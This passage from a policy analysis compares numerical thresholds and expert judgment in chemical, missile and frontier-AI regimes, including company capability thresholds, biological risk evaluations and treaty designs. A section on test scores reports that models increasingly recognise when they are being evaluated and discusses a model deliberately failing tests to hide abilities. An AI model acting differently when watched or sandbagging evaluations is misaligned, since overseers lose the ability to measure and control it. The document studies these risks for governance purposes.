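| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2: stands in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | No threshold in this policy, though Anthropic tests for it separately | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |
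| OpenAI | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts make dangerous new ones | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause severe additional harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm | Speeds up AI progress well beyond past rates, or automates any Google team that improves AI algorithms |

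OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capabilities, which could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", from Critical ones, which could open "unprecedented new pathways".

These thresholds are written descriptions, and test scores are evidence that a model fits them rather than thresholds themselves. The biological and cyber thresholds contain no figures, and the few figures in the AI research thresholds describe costs and speeds. A chemical with a BCF over 5,000 automatically meets the Stockholm criterion for bioaccumulation, but no virology test score is enough by itself to put a model over CB-1.

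The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define tiers of model capability for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

Anthropic has tiers of this kind, and a result from September 2026 shows how it applies them. In a test of how well its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could run a simulated influence campaign, a version without the usual safety training scored in the Tier 2 range for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, calls the result inconclusive for two reasons. The test had only simulated people to persuade, and it seemed saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for it to separate them. The first reason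 is good, but the second is odd, because saturation leaves open how far above the range a model is and gives no reason to think it is below. Anthropic used other evidence here to keep a model out of a tier, whereas the Stockholm committee can use it only to bring a chemical in.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses test scores more formally. It calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reaches one. The company sets an alert threshold on these tests, below the score it would expect from a dangerous model. If a model crosses the alert threshold, experts review all the evidence and decide whether the model has reached the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company concluded that it had not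 reached the critical level.

As in Stockholm screening, a false positive uses up little more than staff time. The risk of a false negative depends on how fast scores rise between tests. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking exercises between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). At that rate, about 16 points a month, a company that had set its alert at 50% would have had about six weeks' notice if the danger began at 75%.

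In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. One analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but criticized the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

### How Anthropic decided on Claude Mythos 5.1

The best-documented recent decision is Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, but treated it as having done so, as it already had with weaker models.

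The evidence on weapons came from automated tests and from people who worked with the model. For most of the automated tests, Anthropic had set a score it would consider notable.

| Evidence | Result | Notable if |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | At least 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | Met every requirement for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 |
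| Analysing and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the 75th percentile |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Better than that model |
| Ratings by biology experts of how much the model helped | Median of 2 out of 4 | No level set |
| Ratings by three chemistry experts | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it 0 | No level set |

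The first three tests concern known weapons. The RNA and virus shell tests concern new ones, which fall under CB-2, so Mythos 5.1 passed both automated tests for that threshold. If the passing scores had been cutoffs, Anthropic would have had to declare the threshold crossed. The company treats the scores as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" to show that a model could design a weapon.

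The results of another exercise were consistent with the scores. Five teams, each made up of a biologist and someone skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five biologists were plant disease specialists. The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, this is probably the strongest evidence that the model was close to that threshold.

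Anthropic nevertheless decided against it because of weaknesses its experts and staff saw while working with the model. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and tended to propose the same design however people phrased the request. It accepted poor plans until someone challenged it. Some of its dose and yield figures were guesses, and it sometimes misreported published findings. People who knew the subject caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward. No expert rated the model as highly as a world-leading specialist.

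The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A chain of difficult steps fails if any step fails, so a model that is good at analysis but bad at judgment can't replace a leading scientist. But by the same reasoning, almost any remaining weakness can justify "not crossed", and every model has some. The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes this objection to thresholds that describe only the final danger. It proposes a series of lower levels, and companies would commit in advance to the results that trigger each one. A company would then have to explain why it was not taking the next step.

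The experts had also worked mostly with an earlier version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards so that it would answer dangerous questions. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. It had seen similar weaknesses in the final model, but accepted that the difference between the versions modestly lowered its confidence.

Despite the finding, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that its decision on Mythos 5 was much less clear than those on earlier models. In effect, there was an undefined level between CB-1 and CB-2 with its own safeguards.

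### From one model to the next

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. In November, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

Comparing each model with the last is efficient, but small improvements add up. Five successive improvements of 10% make a model 61% better than the first, although no single comparison looks alarming. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, made this point about the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden change in advance.

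Mowshowitz quotes results from a new exercise with teams of scientists. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But the best report came from a team of experts, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic's documents don't specify one, so nobody can say whether the company would have decided differently at 30 working days or a feasibility score of 6.

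The dispute over AI research is sharper because that threshold has a number attached. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", and its assessors have looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that they can attribute to AI. Just before the company published its finding on Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of research inside Anthropic by about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. A year's progress takes 192 days at 1.9 times the normal pace and 183 days at twice the pace. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed.

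The problem resembles a BCF of 4,900 against a cutoff of 5,000, except that the uncertainty here is much wider and falls mostly on the high side. Anthropic can reply that an acceleration has to be sustained and that human researchers may deserve some of the credit. Those qualifications are reasonable, but they mean that applying the number requires judgment, even though it looks like a rule. In June, before that estimate, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. These assessments concern the other half of the threshold, replacing researchers, and a model can speed up a laboratory a great deal without replacing its staff.

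### Why scores don't hold still

A chemical's half-life in cold sediment does not change, even if chemists learn to measure it better, but AI scores rise with each new model, so a test quickly stops being useful. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch released its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. If a company had set a threshold at 50% in 2025, it would have been a useful warning for a little over a year at most, and every leading model since would have been above it.

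Anthropic has had the same experience with its tests of AI research. Recent models beat the best human results on many of them, so it didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a drift from formal tests to "vibe checks". Some of that drift is hard to avoid, because once a model passes the tests, a company can only write harder ones, which takes time, or ask experts.

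A model's score also depends on how people test it. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology questions to suit newer models, the order of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic regards differences of this size as meaningless, and they did not matter here because both models were far above the 0.221 benchmark. But Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of the long virology tasks, where the benchmark was 0.80, so a drop of the same size would have put the model below that benchmark.

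Time and tools affect scores even more. In the RNA test, a model normally gets two hours of computer time and no earlier examples. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 24 hours, twice as much text to work with and eight graded reports from an older model, it did better on every measure. Both scores can be correct because they measure the model under different conditions, just as a missile has different ranges with heavy and light warheads. A determined attacker would presumably use the more generous conditions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, estimates that the human participants in the standard RNA test had between 2 and 10 times the model's resources, and raises the concern that Anthropic underestimated what the model could do.

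Models can also refuse to answer questions on dangerous subjects, which lowers their scores without making them less capable. Anthropic therefore tests versions without safeguards, though even those sometimes refuse.

A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing when testers were evaluating it. By examining the internal workings of its models during simulated situations, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested affected a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had not estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

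Most of this evidence comes from tests of whether a model behaves well, where pretending is an obvious worry. To hide an ability, a model would have to fail a test on purpose, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instance of that. Still, a model may recognize that it is being tested, which a chemical cannot do, and no fixed test condition comparable to ECHA's 12°C would solve that problem.

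### Why a trial can disagree with a score

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help people, rather than how well models perform on their own. The trial involved 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

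That seems hard to reconcile with models outscoring virologists on written questions, but the results differ partly because the two methods measure different things. A written test gives the model a well-formed question and marks its answer. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer, and do the work by hand. A model can explain how to keep cells alive without noticing that someone has left them out of the incubator. Anthropic's experts saw a related effect with Mythos 5.1, when the people who knew least missed its errors.

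The other part is statistical. A finding of no significant difference means that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance, and a small trial can miss a large effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of novices finish the tasks without a model and 20% finish with one. A trial of 153 people in two nearly equal groups would detect this doubling only about 41% of the time with a standard statistical test. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 400 people. If dangerous tasks are so hard that even fewer novices finish them, detecting a doubling takes a larger trial still.

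The models tested in the trial were also already old when it was published. The trial is good evidence that written test scores overstated how much models helped novices in mid-2025. It can't show whether Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-1, and it has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with some expertise.

### The best case for numbers

Defenders of numerical thresholds can answer that these arguments apply only to bad tests. METR avoids some of the problems by measuring the length of task a model can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The headline figure is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

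In a simplified version, the success rate on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is the task length in hours at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 8, the model succeeds on 50% of 8-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

Task length in hours is a more meaningful measure than a percentage score on a particular set of questions, because researchers can add longer tasks without changing the unit. It also relates fairly directly to the thresholds for AI research, since a model that reliably completes month-long projects is plainly closer to replacing a researcher than one that manages an afternoon's work. The figure depends on the required success rate, however. The model in the example would be rated at eight hours for 50% success but only about ten minutes for 98%. A threshold would have to specify the success rate, just as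 missile exporters fixed the conditions for calculating range.

The measure still needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. In June METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR based its conclusion partly on earlier trends, the mistakes it saw the model make, and information from Anthropic. So even METR, which has perhaps the best numerical measure in the field, had to rely on judgment as well. Task length in software is also a poor guide to biological weapons, where much of the difficulty is in laboratory work.

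For weapons, an uplift trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which researchers compare what people achieve with and without a model, is a better candidate for a numerical cutoff. It measures something close to the harm that CB-1 describes, and it works even if nobody understands how the model helps. A company could decide before the trial how large an increase would count. But these trials are expensive and slow, and one large enough to be convincing may take longer than the gap between one model and the next. Researchers also can't ethically run a trial that measures the danger directly, so they have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

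These numbers would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. They would work best as triggers for a review, like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

### Companies as judges of their own cases

The most serious objection to overall judgment at AI companies is the conflict of interest. Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold, chose the tests and the experts, decided how much each result counted and announced the conclusion, while it stood to earn money from the model. Chemical companies also supply much of the evidence about their own products, but ECHA or an international committee weighs it.

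A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on its updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The policy had reached version 3.4 in July, less than three years after the first version. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, and the revisions may well have been improvements. But Anthropic can make them without any other party's agreement, whereas the Stockholm parties need consensus to change a figure in Annex D.

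Outside checks exist, mainly for AI research. METR examined Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary, though Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. There was less outside checking for biology. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision found no sign that anyone independent had assessed the CB-2 finding before release. Based on the public evidence, they agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but noted that it might rest on the views of fewer than ten experts. They suggested giving the unpublished data to an independent group, as Anthropic had done with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio for one of its risk reports.

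The companies sometimes decide against their own interests. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological risk in July 2025. In 2026 it announced that, after new test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model. A "cannot rule out" standard requires evidence that a model is safe, and Anthropic applied the same standard when it treated CB-1 as crossed despite its doubts. It did the reverse for CB-2, where its doubts led it to add safeguards but not to find that the model had crossed the threshold.

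The consequences of a finding may also bias a company's judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic commits to keep at least a set level of protection once its models reach the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. For the industry as a whole, it only recommends that developers past certain thresholds make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. A company that had to stop selling a model after it crossed a threshold would have a stronger reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

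Much of the evidence is also secret. Anthropic removed many of its internal measures of research speed from the public version of its August report. Companies have good reasons to withhold details about weapons and some reasons to withhold commercial ones, but outsiders can't recheck the overall judgment, whereas readers of ECHA's document on PFHpA could. No one outside Anthropic has a clear way to make it reopen the CB-2 decision, except perhaps the European Commission under the AI Act.

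## What the cases show, and five designs tried on an AI capability

When a model reaches Google DeepMind's alert score, the company's experts are only obliged to look at it more closely. The 150 km limit on Iraq's missiles determined whether a missile was allowed once experts had worked out its range. Both are numerical cutoffs, but how a cutoff is used seems to explain more about how a case turned out than the subject does.

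| Job of the number | Example | Who decides | Who reviews the decision | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines what is banned | Iraq's 150 km limit | UN inspectors and invited missile experts | The Security Council | A new Security Council resolution |
| Is one sufficient route among several | Stockholm, Annex D | The POPs Review Committee, at screening | The Conference of the Parties | Consensus of the parties |
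| Is the benchmark for all the evidence | REACH, Annex XIII since 2011 | ECHA's committee of national experts | EU courts, for manifest error | A Commission regulation |
| Sets up a presumption | EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | The European Commission | EU courts, or the Commission again at a provider's request | A delegated act, which the Parliament or member governments can block |
| Triggers a review | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | The company's experts | Nobody, except perhaps the European Commission | The company alone |

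Other cases can be sorted the same way. The missile export limits of 300 km in range and 500 kg in payload create a presumption against a sale. Canada's half-life cutoffs trigger a review, and the review of siloxane D5 eventually cleared it.

The wording of a law doesn't always settle how much weight its cutoff carries. The Commission treated the 25% threshold for coal tar pitch as a definition until the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to consider other facts, which turned the threshold into a presumption. The same court's siloxane ruling had the opposite effect on the BCF, making a reliable value above 5,000 close to sufficient by itself. Negotiators who agree on a figure therefore also need to agree on what follows when other evidence conflicts with it, or a court, a committee or a powerful member will decide for them.

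### What recurs

Every regime had to choose the conditions of measurement, such as the temperature of a sediment test, the weight of a warhead or the time an AI model gets for a task. These conditions often mattered more than the cutoff, yet the people who write them are often less prominent than those who set the cutoff. EU legislators adopted the 180-day half-life that decided phenanthrene's case, but the 12°C reference temperature comes from ECHA's guidance. If a treaty fixed a test score for AI models and left the time and tools allowed to a technical annex, whoever wrote the annex would make much of the decision.

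Cutoffs also failed on things unlike those their drafters had in mind, such as PFOS, missiles with chemical warheads and AI models that learn from larger ones. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, calls this the "governance misspecification problem", in which a proxy stops working because of careless drafting or new technology. Few of these failures involved values close to the cutoff. The BCFs of PFHpA in trout and of BCPS were both under 2% of the cutoff. Sending only borderline candidates to experts, the cheapest method in the earlier cost comparison, would have missed both chemicals.

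The evidence that manufacturers design products to fall just under a cutoff comes mostly from missiles, such as Russia's export version of the Iskander and the missile Iraq openly developed in the 1990s. Chemical companies more often replaced a listed substance with a related one that was not yet listed, as when they switched from PFOS to PFHxS. A better cutoff might not have prevented that. AI developers could use distillation to keep a strong model under the EU's compute cutoff, but the EU's duties are recent, and light compared with a ban, so few developers have had much reason to try.

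Open clauses let the Stockholm committee list PFOS and its relatives, but they also led to disputes and delay. The clauses were only part of the cause, since short-chain chlorinated paraffins met the cutoffs and still took ten years, and the brominated dioxins stalled partly because members would not vote. Fixed numbers cause a different kind of delay because they can be slow to change. American airline pilots, for example, had to wait for Congress to raise their retirement age.

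### Where the theory held up

The theory of rules and standards predicted much of this. Kaplow argued that rules suit frequent decisions and standards suit rare ones. That fits both Canada, which used cutoffs to sort thousands of substances, and the Stockholm committee, which has judged its few candidates one by one. Rules and standards also converged, as Schauer expected. The Stockholm committee developed a settled view of the BCF for PFAS, while EU judges loosened the formula for pitch.

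A clear number did not always end arguments, although theorists had also expected it to. For phenanthrene, the argument moved from the cutoff to the temperature. But a narrower argument can be easier to resolve, as when experts settled the range of the Al Samoud 2 in two days.

The theory is less helpful on judicial review because it concentrates on who decides and when, while the EU cases depended on whether the experts could show their reasoning. The Commission lost the pitch case, where it had used a formula, and the titanium dioxide case, where it had relied on expert judgment. ECHA won the melamine case without any cutoff. In these cases, whether a decision was annulled did not depend on whether it used a number.

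### One treaty entry and three invented models

Suppose a treaty has an annex of controlled AI capabilities, and one entry reads "AI that gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon". Developers of a listed model would have to keep it behind strong safeguards and admit inspectors. The entry resembles Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and is hard to apply as written. The World Economic Forum (2025) noted that a ban on AI "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and background knowledge. Negotiators would probably want to add a numerical cutoff.

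Three invented models show what the number would do. The test in the table covers laboratory protocols, and experts average 50% on it.

| Model | Training compute | Test score | Trials with novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 × 10^25 | 20% | None |
| Distilled | 9 × 10^24 | 85% | None |
| Ambiguous | 3 × 10^26 | 97%, like other recent large models | One found no significant difference, and one found clear help |

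A good treaty would leave out the weak model and list the distilled one. The ambiguous model is a hard case on any view. Every design in the next table uses the same figure, 10^25 operations of training compute, and the designs differ only in how they use it.

| Job of the 10^25 cutoff | Weak model | Distilled model | Ambiguous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the entry | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
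| One sufficient route | Listed | Listed if the committee accepts the test score as other evidence | Listed |
| Benchmark for all evidence | Probably listed, if the compute estimate is sound | Listed only if experts decide that compute is a poor guide to distilled models | Listed |
| Presumption | Listed until the developer submits the test score | Listed only if the authority notices it | Listed, because mixed trials are unlikely to rebut the presumption |
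| Triggers a review | Reviewed and not listed | Never reviewed | Depends on the panel |

A treaty entry defined by compute misclassifies both of the models that are easy to judge, leaving out the distilled model and covering the weak one. An open clause can add the distilled model but cannot remove the weak one, because it only widens the entry. A later stage like Stockholm's risk profile could remove the weak model, but it would take more time.

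The presumption can correct both mistakes, but whether it does depends on who has a reason to act. The weak model's developer will gladly submit a poor test score, so the review clears that model with little effort. The panel never hears of the distilled model, because its developer gains nothing by drawing attention to a good score.

Now suppose the number is the experts' average of 50% on the protocol test.

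| Job of the 50% cutoff | Weak model | Distilled model | Ambiguous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the entry | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| One sufficient route | Not listed | Listed | Listed, whatever the trials found |
| Benchmark for all evidence | Not listed | Listed | Listed unless experts find the saturated test unreliable |
| Presumption | Not listed | Listed unless the developer rebuts it | Listed unless the trials persuade the authority |
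| Triggers a review | Not reviewed | Reviewed and probably listed | Depends on the panel |

All five designs now classify the easy models correctly. How a design uses the number matters most when the number is a poor measure of the danger, and a better measure removes most of the difference between designs.

A cutoff based on a test score goes out of date quickly, though. Once ordinary models pass 50%, a treaty that defines the entry by the score will list nearly all of them, and a panel that reviews every model above the cutoff will have just as many to review. Harmless models already reach the ambiguous model's score of 97%, so that score is weak evidence of hazard, and a treaty that listed the model on it alone would be right only by luck.

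A treaty would also have to settle whether one dangerous ability is enough to list a model. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* contrasted Meta's framework, which applied safeguards only when a model had every ability a threat scenario needs, with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may apply them when it has only some. The distilled model might explain protocols very well but be useless at spotting a novice's mistakes, so under Meta's approach it could stay off the list despite a score of 85%.

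### Two panels and one set of evidence

A panel judging the ambiguous model can make its reasoning checkable by putting numbers on it. It starts with the prior odds that the model would give novices serious help, estimated before looking at the evidence on it. If one in five models of this kind would, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

The panel then gives each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the model gives serious help, divided by its probability if the model does not. A ratio above 1 counts towards listing and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

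| Evidence | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 97% on a saturated test | 3 | 2 |
| Trial with no significant difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trial that found clear help | 4 | 2 |

The odds after the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by all three ratios, and the probability is those odds divided by one plus those odds.

First panel: 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5, and 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%

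Second panel: 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%

The panels agree on the prior odds and on the trial that found nothing. They disagree about the test score, and disagree more about the trial that found help. The second panel would reach 50% if it accepted only the first panel's ratio for that trial, and 43% if it accepted only the first panel's ratio for the test score. The members should therefore discuss the trial first, perhaps how many novices took part or whether their tasks resembled the dangerous ones. If the panels had written only "likely" and "unlikely", the members would not know which disagreement to discuss first.

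Multiplying the ratios assumes that, if the panel knew whether the model was dangerous, one result would give no further information about the others. This kind of independence is doubtful here. Suppose the model has memorised published protocols but cannot help when an experiment goes wrong. It might do well on the written test and in a trial whose tasks closely follow published protocols, yet be of little use to a novice who gets stuck. The positive trial would then add little to the test result. If the first panel cut its ratio for the trial from 4 to 1.5 to allow for this, its answer would fall from 60% to 36%. Chemical experts face the same risk when two studies test some of the same people, as two of the PFHpA studies did.

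Whether the disagreement matters depends on how sure the treaty requires a panel to be. Listing makes sense when the odds of danger are greater than the harm of a wrong listing divided by the harm of missing a dangerous model. The panels' odds are 1.5 and 0.5, so they reach opposite decisions only if a wrong listing does between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much harm as a miss. If governments believe a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong listing, the required odds are 0.1, or a probability of about 9%, and both panels list the model.

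But the prior odds of 0.25 already exceed the required 0.1, so the panels would list the model before looking at any evidence. Even a model whose only evidence was a negative trial would stay on the list, with a probability of 11%. With such a low requirement, listing would depend almost entirely on the prior odds, and governments would argue about those instead.

Rival governments could also choose their ratios to suit their own companies. A treaty could reduce this risk by having the panel fix a range of ratios for each kind of result before it knows whose model it is judging. The treaty would also need a rule for combining the two panels' probabilities. If listing requires a probability above 50%, averaging them gives about 47% and keeps the model off the list, while a rule that requires only one panel to exceed 50% would list it. Negotiators would have to choose the rule before the first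 hard case, because afterwards each side would know which rule it prefers.

### What treaty drafters have proposed

Published proposals for AI treaties mostly avoid these difficulties by limiting compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight of them. Four would ban training runs above a set number of operations, which is 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the figure open. The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the chemical regimes' cutoffs for the same property differ by a factor of about six at most. The 10^25 limit comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes the result as a "Compute Pause Button".

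The most detailed is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It uses compute as "an available proxy" for capability, which would be the preferred basis for limits but can't be confidently predicted before training. Training runs above the 10^24 limit are banned, while 10^22 triggers a review in which inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run. If later monitoring shows worrying capabilities, a technical body can order a pause, but the article on training sets no cutoff for what counts as worrying.

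The same draft has two lists similar to the annexes of a chemical treaty. The first is a whitelist, kept by the technical body, of the only training methods developers may use above 10^22 operations. A new method would stay illegal at this scale until the body approved it, whereas Stockholm's annexes list what is forbidden, so a chemical that no committee has examined stays legal. The second list covers research, which the technical body would sort into "controlled" and "prohibited" work based on whether it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. This test has no numerical cutoff, so even the strictest compute treaty leaves some of its hardest decisions to judgment.

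Another approach uses a numerical cutoff only to decide which models come under oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which models above a compute threshold come under oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes then judges whether development should pause. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues among AI scientists, asks governments to register models above "certain compute or capability thresholds" but doesn't specify the thresholds.

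None of these proposals gives criteria for listing a capability that are as specific as Annex D's. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" limits by the end of 2026. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda that builds on the appeal, lists choosing good limits and turning them into legal text as work still to be done. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

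An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), comes closer. It argues that AI has no counterpart to the hazard categories that regulators use for nuclear facilities. It would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish a common scale within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. If they did, a treaty could use the scale, as the UN Security Council used the missile exporters' list. But the proposal doesn't specify how the agencies would assign a model to a level.

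### Numbers or judgment for an AI treaty

The small number of candidates favours judgment. Epoch AI has counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's cutoff, and a panel could examine each one, which Canada could not have done with 23,000 chemicals. The weakness of the available measures also favours judgment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers restrictions based directly on capability and concludes that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that would withstand attempts to evade them.

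Compute is easier to specify but becomes a worse guide every year. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), who drafted the superintelligence treaty, cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. They set their ban below the level at which they expected danger, to leave a margin. A tenfold margin would last about 2.1 years, because 3^2.1 is about 10. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would leave less than four months of the margin. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as compute. Even so, they acknowledged in the version published in July 2026 that new development methods could weaken the agreement.

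The best argument for a numerical cutoff is speed, because a compute limit applies before training starts. Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, one of the Stockholm committee's quicker cases, took almost three years to get from screening to a recommendation. Anthropic made three separate decisions about dangerous biological capabilities between September and November 2026. A panel working at the committee's pace would rule on models no longer in use.

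Distrust between governments is another reason to use numerical cutoffs. PBS News summed up the American and Chinese positions in the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (September 2026) with the words "They each see the other as the problem". If a panel with members from both countries listed an American model and cleared a similar Chinese one, Washington would suspect bias, and the panel's reasons might not persuade it. The drafters of the superintelligence treaty argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret vague words, citing a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

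Finke warns that governments may weigh the risks differently from an expert council, for example by caring more about unemployment than about AI escaping human control, and may be more or less cautious. If the council's decisions were binding, governments might see this as a limit on their sovereignty and decline to join. This is a good reason for the council to recommend and governments to decide, as under the Stockholm Convention. However, governments can then add exemptions, as they did for chlorpyrifos.

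Verification is the third argument for numbers, and it is weaker than it looks. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can establish how much a model would help a novice. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a company trained a model within the rules. The superintelligence draft compensates by requiring on-site inspectors and making owners switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify. Governments would accept those terms only if they were already very worried.

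Finke describes the general problem as a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, though for the slightly different question of when governments should relax a limit on compute. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability because anyone can check the date, but low on accuracy because the date is unrelated to the danger. Progress in preparing for AI's risks scores high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. For governments that take the risk as seriously as nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke would rank accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

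That ranking would favour judgment for the entry on biological weapons. The arguments for numbers are strongest before a training run starts, when there is no model to test. The entry concerns what a finished model can do for a novice, and compute was a poor guide to that for two of the three invented models. Distrust remains a problem, but a number that both sides can verify is of limited use if it measures the wrong thing. The missile exporters' cutoff worked among distrustful governments because range and payload were close to what those governments feared.

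### What a combined design needs

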